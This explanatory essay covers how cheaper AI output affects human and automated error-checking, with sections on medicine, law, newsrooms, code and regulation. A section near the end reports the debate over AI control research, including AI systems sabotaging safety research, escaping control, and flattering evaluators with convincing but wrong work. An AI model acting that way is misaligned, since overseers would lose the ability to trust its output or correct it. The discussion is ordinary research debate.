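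Combining several people's answers usually reduced the misses, but it didn't help in that case, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most people make. A firm could instead send back any page that even one reviewer flags. If three reviewers each miss 60% of errors independently, the firm would miss only 22%, but it would also send back more good pages.

A more accurate AI can therefore make the finished work worse. Suppose the translation AI's error rate falls from 5% to 2%, and the reviewer, who now seldom finds anything, catches 40% of errors instead of 80%. The share of printed pages with an error rises from 1% to 1.2%. But if the AI's error rate falls to 1%, only 0.6% of printed pages contain an error, even with the less careful reviewer.

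### Professionals who see wrong advice

Training people to use AI doesn't reliably protect them from its mistakes. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers randomly assigned some doctors to receive correct suggestions and others to receive suggestions with serious planted errors. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025, according to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

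Experience helps human reviewers catch errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
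|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of the gap arises because correct suggestions help. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, cites a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without advice, though correct advice helped them a great deal. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its answer is harder to check, which is when a check would be most useful.

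Business consultants made similar mistakes in a study by Dell'Acqua and others that Lijo re-examined. On a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those with GPT-4 were right 70.6% of the time and took 30.9 minutes. Those who also received an overview of how to write prompts were right 60% of the time and took 26.2 minutes.

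Experts asked to check an AI's output miss many errors, especially small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted. They caught 55% of the ratings that were wrong by four points, but only 29% of those wrong by two. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

A clearer display may not make human review more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways of showing people what an AI agent had done. With a new design that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

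These experiments show what happens when the AI is wrong, but they overstate how often bad advice does harm, because the researchers planted many errors or chose a task the AI was bad at. A hospital deciding whether to use such a tool would also have to count the cases where correct advice prevents a doctor's mistake.

### When reviewers have no time

In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months while spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims where the treatment didn't match an approved diagnosis, and the doctors signed off the rejections in batches.

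At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 rejections take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Cigna disputed the report and said that the system speeds up payment for routine care that patients have already received. The software was far simpler than a language model, and some of the rejections were surely correct. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' approval added almost nothing to the software's decision. Checking for a doctor's signature would not have revealed this, because every rejection had one.

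### Can AI check AI?

An AI checker costs very little and can read everything, but it misses many errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested one on published AI research papers. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and people confirmed 83% of the possible mistakes it flagged in other papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) compared several systems on 100 planted errors and found that every system struggled to notice when something was missing from a paper.

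Suppose the cooker firm can buy an AI check that catches 60% of errors for one cent a page. After this check, two pages in 100 still contain an error, compared with one in 100 after the $8 human review. If the firm also pays for the human review, the reviewer has fewer errors left to find, so she is worth her fee only when an error costs more than $500, up from $200 without the AI check.

If an error costs between $200 and $500, a sensible firm will therefore replace the reviewer with the AI check, and reliability will fall from 99% to 98%. If an error costs more than $500, the firm will use both, and reliability will reach 99.6%. This assumes that the reviewer still catches 80% of the errors that the AI misses. She will catch fewer if the AI misses mostly hard ones.

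A checker is also less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the draft. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, weaker models scored too high because the grader counted shared mistakes as correct.

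*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap in models' errors. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

To see how this affects the detection rate, suppose a second model answers the same questions as the first and flags any question where their answers differ. Suppose the second model also gives wrong answers to half of the questions the first gets wrong.

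| How often two wrong answers match | Share of the first model's errors caught |
|---|---|
| 33%, as by chance | 83% |
| 60%, as Kim and colleagues found | 70% |
| 87%, as on Colombian law | 56% |

AI checkers can do much better when they compare a draft with an outside record. In Lijo's experiment, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line in the company's filing that revealed the mistake. Telling the reviewer to treat the drafter's stated error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. A firm could avoid this by having the software look up every figure, whatever the stated error rate.

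Asking a tool to reread its own work seems to achieve less. In *The Checking Problem*, this second pass made the process take 2.3 times as long, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

AI judges may also change how people work. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images, with a bonus for the best ones. They told some that a person would judge the captions and others that ChatGPT would. People who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions (an average of 251 characters, compared with 229) but spent less time on each (85 seconds, compared with 94). For a given length, their captions were somewhat worse, whether people or AI graded them.

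The people who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools such as language models. Captions written with such help tended to be better, so this doesn't explain the lower quality. The loss of quality was modest, and grading all the captions by AI cost $11.67, compared with $6,480 for three graduate students. Many firms would accept slightly worse captions for that saving, but they should weigh the change in their workers' output against it.

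### Newsrooms that still check every story

Some organisations that use AI every day have kept human review. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes three Norwegian news organisations. At VG, the country's largest newspaper, AI suggests headlines, search terms and other details for about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions first. In October 2026 it rejected about one in six attempts across all newsrooms using the system. A journalist then checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

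At the regional newspaper Bergens Tidende, AI writes a short version of each finished story, and the story's reporter checks it. The paper's development editor estimates that checking takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, compared with three to five minutes to write the short version by hand. An editor then spends another minute or two on it. About one in ten short versions needs a fix, usually because of clumsy grammar or a missed main point, and the paper knows of no critical mistake it has published this way.

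These are editors' estimates, not measurements, and two of the organisations help fund Trattner's research centre. His explanation is still convincing. The reporter already knows what the summary should say, whereas an office worker who receives an AI-written report from a colleague first has to find out the right answer. In a survey by BetterUp and Stanford that Trattner cites, employees said each piece of poor AI work took them nearly two hours to deal with.

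Cheap AI also hasn't given Bergens Tidende's reporters much more to check. They publish 15 to 20 of their own stories a day, and the AI writes one short version of each. If the newspaper let AI write 500 extra stories a day, its staff would have to check stories they hadn't reported, and the check would lose its main advantage, which is that the person checking already knows the story.

Editors at the third organisation, the small local paper Fjell-Ljom, tested AI on hundreds of stories. They concluded that a good model is not enough and that the newsroom also has to control how people use it (Vold, 2026, *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*, "The newsroom must own the workflow, not just the test").

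### Where a computer can do the checking

Checking a mathematical proof no longer has to take much human time. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then tests every step against fixed rules of logic. Unlike a language model, which guesses from examples, the program won't accept a false step because it looks familiar. If an AI produces 1,000 bad proofs and one good one, the program can reject the bad ones for little more than the cost of running a computer.

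A person still has to check that the AI proved the right statement. If someone wants a result about all whole numbers but accidentally writes it for even numbers only, Lean will accept a valid proof of the narrower statement. Reading the statement and its definitions usually takes far less time than checking a long proof line by line, so as proofs become cheaper and more numerous, the number of reviewers doesn't have to grow as fast.

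Software tests offer some of the same benefit, but they catch only the failures somebody thought to test for. The cooker firm can use a program to check that every number in the English manual also appears in the Polish one. That would catch a wrong pressure setting, but not a warning that says to open the valve instead of closing it.

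## What happens to safety margins where errors do serious harm?

Where a mistake can kill someone or lose them a court case, several people often check the same work, because any one of them will miss something. Cheap AI makes it tempting to drop one of those checks. A large Swedish trial of breast screening dropped most second readings by radiologists without any sign that more cancers were missed. Lawyers who relied on unchecked AI drafts have had much worse results.

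### How several checks make a margin

Suppose 2% of a hospital's medicine orders initially contain an error. A second doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse check every order in turn, and each independently catches 90% of the remaining errors. Each check costs $1.

| Check | Errors reaching it, per million orders | Errors it catches | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doctor | 20,000 | 18,000 | $56 |
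| Pharmacist | 2,000 | 1,800 | $556 |
| Nurse | 200 | 180 | $5,556 |

*Invented example.*

Only 20 wrong orders in a million reach a patient, but 200 would if the hospital dropped the nurse's check. An AI that wrote the orders would have to cut the error rate from 2% to 0.2% to make up for the missing check. If it made half as many errors as the doctors, five times as many wrong orders would reach patients without the nurse's check as do now.

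The nurse reads more than 5,500 orders for each error she finds. Her check is still worth its cost if an uncaught error does more than $5,556 of harm. A tenfold insulin dose certainly does that much harm, but a late vitamin pill does not. If an AI really did cut the original error rate to 0.2%, her check would be worth its cost only if an uncaught error did more than $55,556 of harm, and the hospital might reasonably move her to other work.

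The margin can also shrink when all the checks stay in place. If all three people relax because two others are also checking, and each catches 70% of errors instead of 90%, then out of every million orders, 540 wrong ones get through, 27 times as many as before.

Lower prices also increase the volume of output. A hospital that produces ten times as many documents at half the error rate creates five times as many errors for someone to deal with. The extra documents may still be worth having, especially for patients who would otherwise have had none.

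### Why nobody notices a missing check

In a small hospital with 100 orders a day, the nurse finds an error about once every eight weeks. Without her, about seven wrong orders a year reach patients, instead of fewer than one. If one in 20 of those does harm that anyone notices, the hospital has about a 70% chance of seeing no such case in the first year, while the saving on her time appears in the first month's accounts.

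The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen thought that many disasters begin when everyday pressures move work towards the limit of what is safe. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes people as having some freedom in how they do a job, within three limits: the firm must not go bankrupt, the staff must not have more work than they can bear, and the work must stay safe. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do things, and both pressures move the work towards the third limit.

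Having several defences makes the drift harder to see. If one person skips a check, other checks usually catch the error, so the shortcut seems harmless. Its actual risk depends on which shortcuts other people have taken, often in departments the first person knows nothing about. Rasmussen concludes that layered defences tend to decay over time where cost pressure dominates.

His main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. He traces the accident to separate decisions about the ship's equipment, cargo loads, passenger numbers, docking and timetable. Each decision-maker was trying to run their own part of the business efficiently, and none of them could see how the decisions combined.

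Rasmussen starts from disasters that have already happened, so his cases can't show how many firms dropped a safety check and came to no harm. He thinks that working close to a limit everyone can see may be safer than relying on a large margin that shrinks unnoticed, so he doesn't recommend the widest possible margin.

### One radiologist instead of two

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace most second readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software rated the risk in each woman's images and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the lower-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones.

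About 90% of examinations in the AI group were each read by one radiologist rather than two, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That makes about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, which fits the 44% fall in reading work the trial measured.

The hardest test of the new arrangement was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

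| Result | Two radiologists | AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*The detection figures come from an earlier analysis of the same trial.*

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a press release, presents the 12% fall in interval cancers as an effect of the AI. It could easily be chance. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI arrangement if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, so it passed narrowly. Even an 18% increase would mean only about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

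Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening than the other group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening. Others might never have made the woman ill, in which case her treatment was unnecessary. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* leans towards a real benefit, because most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should help to settle the question.

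Losing the second reader did little damage, probably because a second radiologist had few cancers left to find. Two independent checks that each caught 90% of cancers would together miss 1%, but in the ordinary group, which had two readers, 26% of cancers came to light only after a clear result. Most of these interval cancers were probably not visible on the mammogram, since estimates cited in the press release suggest that radiologists could have spotted only 20% to 30% of such cancers at the previous screening. The AI also examined every image, so a woman with one human reader still got a second check of a kind.

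Results from other countries are similar. In Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings after AI was introduced, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison was randomised, so other differences may explain part of the gain.

The MASAI trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which pools a decade of studies, found that the accuracy of AI working alone varied so much that a new programme should test the system on its own patients rather than rely on the average. Jessie Gommers, the trial paper's first author, says the trial does not support replacing radiologists, because at least one still read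 every examination.

A programme could also keep both radiologists and add the AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Three readers did better than the usual two. This approach uses AI's low price to widen the safety margin, but it doesn't save radiologists any time.

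### Notes that doctors no longer write

A doctor who writes up a consultation has to recall what happened, and may notice a mistake while doing so. An AI scribe replaces that step with a draft for the doctor to read.

All the AI scribes that Ontario approved made errors in its test, but the errors were in drafts that no treating doctor had corrected yet. How many errors stay in patients' records depends on how carefully doctors review the drafts.

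Suppose a doctor sees 25 patients a day and one draft in ten contains a serious error. If she reads the drafts carefully and catches 90% of those errors, one gets into the records every four days, compared with ten if she stops reading.

If a drafted medical note lists the wrong drug, the error may do no harm that day, because the patient leaves with the right prescription. But another doctor may later rely on the note and prescribe the wrong drug. The uncorrected error can also weaken several later checks. For example, a pharmacist who compares the new prescription with the note will miss the error because the two agree.

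### Invented cases in court

A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its accuracy and ordinarily checks it by looking up each case cited. AI drafts make that check easy to skip because an invented citation looks like a real one. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first well-known example, a brief filed in New York in 2023 cited seven cases that did not exist.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 cases from around the world, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. More than half date from 2026, but the quarterly count has been falling: 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would end at about 200, though Charlotin may still find decisions he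 has missed.

Charlotin mostly credits better AI, and thinks there are not many cases, all things considered. Some evidence counts against better AI as the explanation. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall steadily. GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. OpenAI has released better models since, so the comparison doesn't rule out his explanation for 2026.

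The errors may also have become harder to spot. In February 2026 a US federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 16 invented quotations, most of them attributed to real cases, and five other serious misstatements. The brief also claimed that one earlier decision had reversed a penalty, when the decision had upheld it. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod notes in the court's opinion, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), that false quotations from real cases are now common and harder to recognise than fake cases.

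Software can catch the crudest of these errors almost for free. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in a database and flags any it can't find. It would catch an invented case but miss a false quotation from a real one, which someone can find only by reading the decision. Hicks also describes tests in which the strongest models conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice such mistakes, so the errors that remain as software removes the obvious ones need the most expensive check.

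Buyers who pay for a specialist tool still need to read its output. A 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real documents.

Lawyers account for more than 800 of the cases in Charlotin's database. Most of the others involve people representing themselves, with no lawyer to check their filings. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that these people may gain the most from AI, but often lack access to legal databases and don't know that AI can invent cases. AI also lets them file much longer documents. Judges and opposing lawyers then have to do the checking, although they didn't choose the tool and get none of the saving.

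Courts have turned to heavier penalties because lighter ones did not deter people. A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended the case and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false AI citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Another judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, as Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports.

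A small fine may not be enough to make a lawyer check a brief. Suppose a proper check takes five hours, worth $1,500. If a $2,500 fine were the only risk, a lawyer would expect to save money by skipping the check unless they put the chance of a fine above 60%. With a $39,000 payment, the threshold falls to about 4%. Most lawyers also risk losing their reputation and their clients, which may be why the great majority don't end up in the database.

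Some authorities now want to spell out the duty to check. California's state bar and Texas have proposed rules that would make lawyers or other signers responsible for whether their citations are real. The appeals court in *Fletcher* considered requiring everyone to certify that a person had checked any AI-written text, but decided that its existing rules covered the problem. The database counts only the errors that courts noticed, so it can't show how many false citations they missed.

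### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

Software teams usually have several defences against errors. Automatic tests run on each change, a colleague reads it, and the firm may release it to a few users first. When an AI writes code quickly, the colleague who has to read it comes under the most pressure.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a software team makes 100 changes a week and ten contain a serious fault. Tests catch eight of the ten, and a colleague who reads the changes catches one of the other two, so one fault a week reaches users. With AI, the team makes 500 changes a week and only 5% of them, or 25, contain a serious fault. The tests still catch 80% of the faults, which leaves five. If the colleague no longer has time to read the changes, all five reach users. To get back to one a week, she would have to read five times as many changes and catch 80% of the faults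 the tests miss, instead of half.

A staged release limits the damage from faults that nobody catches. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. A bug in its automatic checking software had let the update through, and the company sent it to customers all at once. It later introduced staged releases for such updates. The accident shows how much can depend on one automatic check when there is no later safeguard, though it is not evidence about AI-written code. A firm that lets AI tests approve AI-written changes takes a similar risk if the tests overlook the same problems as the AI that wrote the changes.

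### When AI does the safety research

AI developers hope to use AI to work out how to make more powerful AI safe. Researchers who understand the problem well enough to recognise a wrong answer may no longer check that work.

The AI researcher John Wentworth thinks this could end in disaster. His 2025 essay *The Case Against AI Control Research* criticises work on AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if they deliberately work against their developers. Wentworth accepts that the first very powerful systems might do this, but thinks most of the danger comes from other sources.

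In the story Wentworth considers most likely, a developer asks an AI system how to keep a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people, under human control. The system produces research that looks good but is wrong, which he calls "slop". The developer can't test the answer on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives. The developer believes the problem is solved, builds the superintelligence and loses control of it, even if the AI that did the research never deceived anyone on purpose.

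He expects the obvious checks to fail too. An AI trained to please people may come up with clever arguments for the research team's favourite ideas. If the team asks it to attack its own proposal, it may produce a defence that sounds convincing but has a fatal gap. Even if the team establishes that the AI is not plotting against it, the AI's honest research can still be wrong.

Buck Shlegeris, a leading advocate of control research, replied that this was a reasonable account of the field's limits but a poor reason to give control less than about 20% of safety effort. He thinks stopping an AI from escaping or sabotaging research would help in a wide range of futures. He also sees control research as including the work of getting useful research out of an AI that is trying to sabotage it. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their disagreement about how likely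 early sabotage is and how hard it would be to prevent, but had not argued it out.

Another reader assumed made-up risks of catastrophe, 10% from early systems and 99% from superintelligence, and concluded that both problems deserve billions of dollars. Humanity has to survive both stages, so on those numbers its chance is 0.9%. Removing the early risk would raise that only to 1%, while cutting the later risk from 99% to 90% would raise it to 9%. This supports Wentworth's focus on the later risk, unless the early risk is much cheaper to reduce.

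One reader in the debate asked whether people could decide if the AI was trustworthy by testing it on problems with checkable answers, such as old puzzles in physics or biology. Another replied that an AI might solve those and still produce slop about superintelligence. Training rewards whatever evaluators approve of, so where they can't tell right from wrong, an answer that suits their biases can score higher than a correct one.

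Other replies are more hopeful. AI systems might produce evidence of danger convincing enough to make developers slow down. Or researchers might only need to build systems trustworthy and competent enough to take over safety research, which is a smaller task than solving the problem of superintelligence in one step.

Nobody can measure the error rate of research about machines that don't yet exist, but there is evidence that poor AI-written material gets past the ordinary checks on research. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained at least 146,932 references to works that don't exist. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them. A reviewer can look up a reference in a minute or two, but may need days to find a subtle flaw in an argument. However, reviewers may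 skip references because they seldom affect a paper's conclusions, and may do better at checking the argument. The audit supports Wentworth's point that bad work can pass as good, but it can't show whether developers would stake everything on such work.

### Why did the margin hold in breast screening?

The Swedish researchers compared AI and radiologist working together with the arrangement they would replace. They also waited two years to count the interval cancers, which both had missed. Ontario measured only its scribes' drafts. A developer in Wentworth's story can't check for missed errors by waiting, because the first clear sign of a mistake could be a disaster.

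Finding errors is not enough to prevent them. Opposing lawyers have good reason to look for false citations and often find them, yet lawyers keep submitting them. A lawyer decides alone whether to read the cited cases, and the filing looks the same either way. In the MASAI trial, by contrast, the women's results still depended on a radiologist reading the images, and the trial's rules, rather than a busy radiologist, decided who got only one reader.

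It also helped that radiologists have a definite question to answer about each image, and that the second radiologist to read it had few visible cancers left to find. A lawyer who skips the only careful reading of a brief gives up far more protection against error.

The result may not last in everyday use. MASAI followed women for two years after one screening. If hospitals use the time saved to give each radiologist more images, or if radiologists come to rely on the AI's marks, the remaining human check could weaken as Rasmussen describes. A programme that keeps counting interval cancers would detect the problem about two years after it began.

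## What keeps reliability up when prices fall?

A well-informed buyer who bears the whole loss from errors has no reason to drop a worthwhile check just because the work got cheaper. Reliability is more likely to fall when the buyer doesn't know the error rate or when other people suffer the harm. A law can require the check, or make the buyer or supplier pay for the damage. Certificates and sampling can show buyers how many errors they are getting.

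### Laws that require a person to decide

When a health insurer wrongly refuses to pay for treatment, it saves money at the patient's expense. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) cites a survey of 93 US insurers, 84% of which used AI or machine learning for tasks such as deciding whether to approve treatment in advance.

Some states now allow only clinicians to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Illinois requires a "clinical peer" to make that decision. Texas bars automated systems from making it "wholly or partly", according to the American Medical Association. Seven states passed laws limiting insurers' use of AI in 2026, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).

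Requiring human review can achieve little on its own. Many states already required a doctor to review medical denials, yet doctors at Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each one. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing off 50 took ten seconds. Cigna disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

In 2014 Cigna considered automatically rejecting some claims for a nerve test that it had always paid for. It expected to reject more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 a claim. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars. At that price, paying for the test would have been cheaper. A rule that forced doctors to read each patient's file could therefore have protected most of these patients, even if the doctors never overturned a rejection. It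 would also have made Cigna pay for some unnecessary tests, and Alan Muney, who helped to create the system, argues that everyone gains when insurers avoid such costs.

Some newer laws cover results as well as signatures. According to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*, Washington requires annual reports on denials made with the help of AI. Maryland requires quarterly reports of denials, and its insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase.

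These state laws leave out many patients. Federal law exempts health plans from most state insurance rules when the employer pays the medical claims itself, and most Americans insured through a private employer are in such plans. The Trump administration also wants Congress to override state AI laws it considers "cumbersome".

The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of decision. Under its human-oversight rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design "high-risk" systems so that the people in charge can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. The design must also help those people stay aware of their tendency to trust the machine too much. The EU has postponed these rules. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, they will start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August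 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested how well people catch face-recognition errors. Even untrained reviewers caught some false matches, but at the strictest setting, where the software wrongly matches about one pair of strangers in 100,000, their detection rate was less than half the rate at looser settings. The strictest setting may still be better overall. For example, if it cuts false matches from 100 to 10 and the detection rate falls from 80% to 40%, six false matches get through instead of 20. A second reviewer may add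 little, because two strangers who look alike to one person will often look alike to another.

### Do these rules excuse bad systems?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that they can do harm. People are generally poor at overseeing algorithms, so the promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. When the system fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before they start.

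The experiments on radiologists, recruiters and consultants support Green's view of how people perform. But they don't show that every kind of review fails, and a rule can require evidence that a review works. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check. An auditor can use a checklist to ask whether reviewers have had training and whether the system has a stop button. This is cheap, but an office where doctors sign 50 denials in ten seconds might pass. Or the auditor can watch reviewers and count how many errors they catch. That takes expertise and money, the results may not apply to another workplace, and the auditor may have to repeat the test whenever the staff or the software changes. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing where it leaves doubt.

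One practical way to test reviewers is to plant known errors among the real cases, which *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends where natural errors are too rare to measure. Many airports already use software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags, which also keeps screeners alert and shows them how well they are doing. If a translation firm plants 100 errors and its reviewer finds 80, her true detection rate for that kind of error is probably between 71% and 87%. The test adds little cost because the firm already pays her to read.

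Testing also needs someone with the power to act on the result. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose several layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a single report, someone else might track the software's errors over weeks, and a compliance officer can order the developer to retrain it. They share Green's worry that bad oversight can leave people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

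Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the EU's rule puts too much of the duty on the AI's developer and doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of overtrust. A developer can warn a benefits office about overtrust, but it can't stop a manager from giving each officer 200 cases a day.

### Making someone pay for the harm

Liability rules leave the buyer free to choose but change how much an error costs the buyer. In the earlier example, a buyer who bore a tenth of the harm skipped an $8 review unless an error did more than $2,000 of damage. If the law makes the buyer compensate victims in full, the threshold falls to $200, the same as for society as a whole. Making a translation agency liable could have the same effect, even if its customers can't tell whether it checks its translations.

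The incentive weakens when victims can't trace the harm. If only one victim in ten can prove what went wrong, the buyer again expects to pay a tenth of the loss, and the threshold returns to $2,000.

Liability also gives a firm less reason to check its work when the firm couldn't pay for the harm. Suppose one page in 100,000 contains an error that would do $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100 a page, so an $8 review that catches 80% of such errors prevents an average of $80 of harm. But a firm with only $100,000 can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $1 a page and the $8 review would save it only 80 cents.

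The EU's new Product Liability Directive is meant to make tracing easier. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary. The full text, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims don't have to prove the manufacturer was careless. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective (Product Law Perspective).

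The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. A customer scalded because of a mistranslated pressure setting could claim against the cooker firm, since instructions are part of what makes a product safe. Lost money, discrimination and invasions of privacy don't by themselves trigger liability under the directive. Someone who lost a benefit because of a faulty AI decision would have to rely on other laws.

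The same gap affects customers of AI agents that handle money. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan's clients bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the directive will not cover these losses.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The Italian MEP Brando Benifei argues for new rules in an interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). One difficulty is deciding who should pay when one company builds a model, another adapts it and a third uses it. In October 2026, European lawmakers were still divided over whether to revive the rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

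It is too early to know whether the new directive makes companies check more. Court sanctions have not stopped lawyers from filing invented citations, and compensation can arrive too late to change a decision, as it did for the victims of Robodebt.

### Can insurance help?

Insurance can solve the problem of the firm that can't pay. In the $10 million example, an insurer covering the full loss would have to charge at least $100 a page without review and $20 with it. The firm would save $80 a page on its premium by spending $8 on a reviewer. This works only if the firm has to buy insurance and the insurer can tell whether the review happens. If the premium is the same either way, insurance removes the firm's reason to check.

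Some insurers have taken steps to limit their cover for AI-related claims. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude such claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A firm without cover has more reason to check its work if it has a lot to lose, but if it has little, the exclusion mainly leaves victims without compensation.

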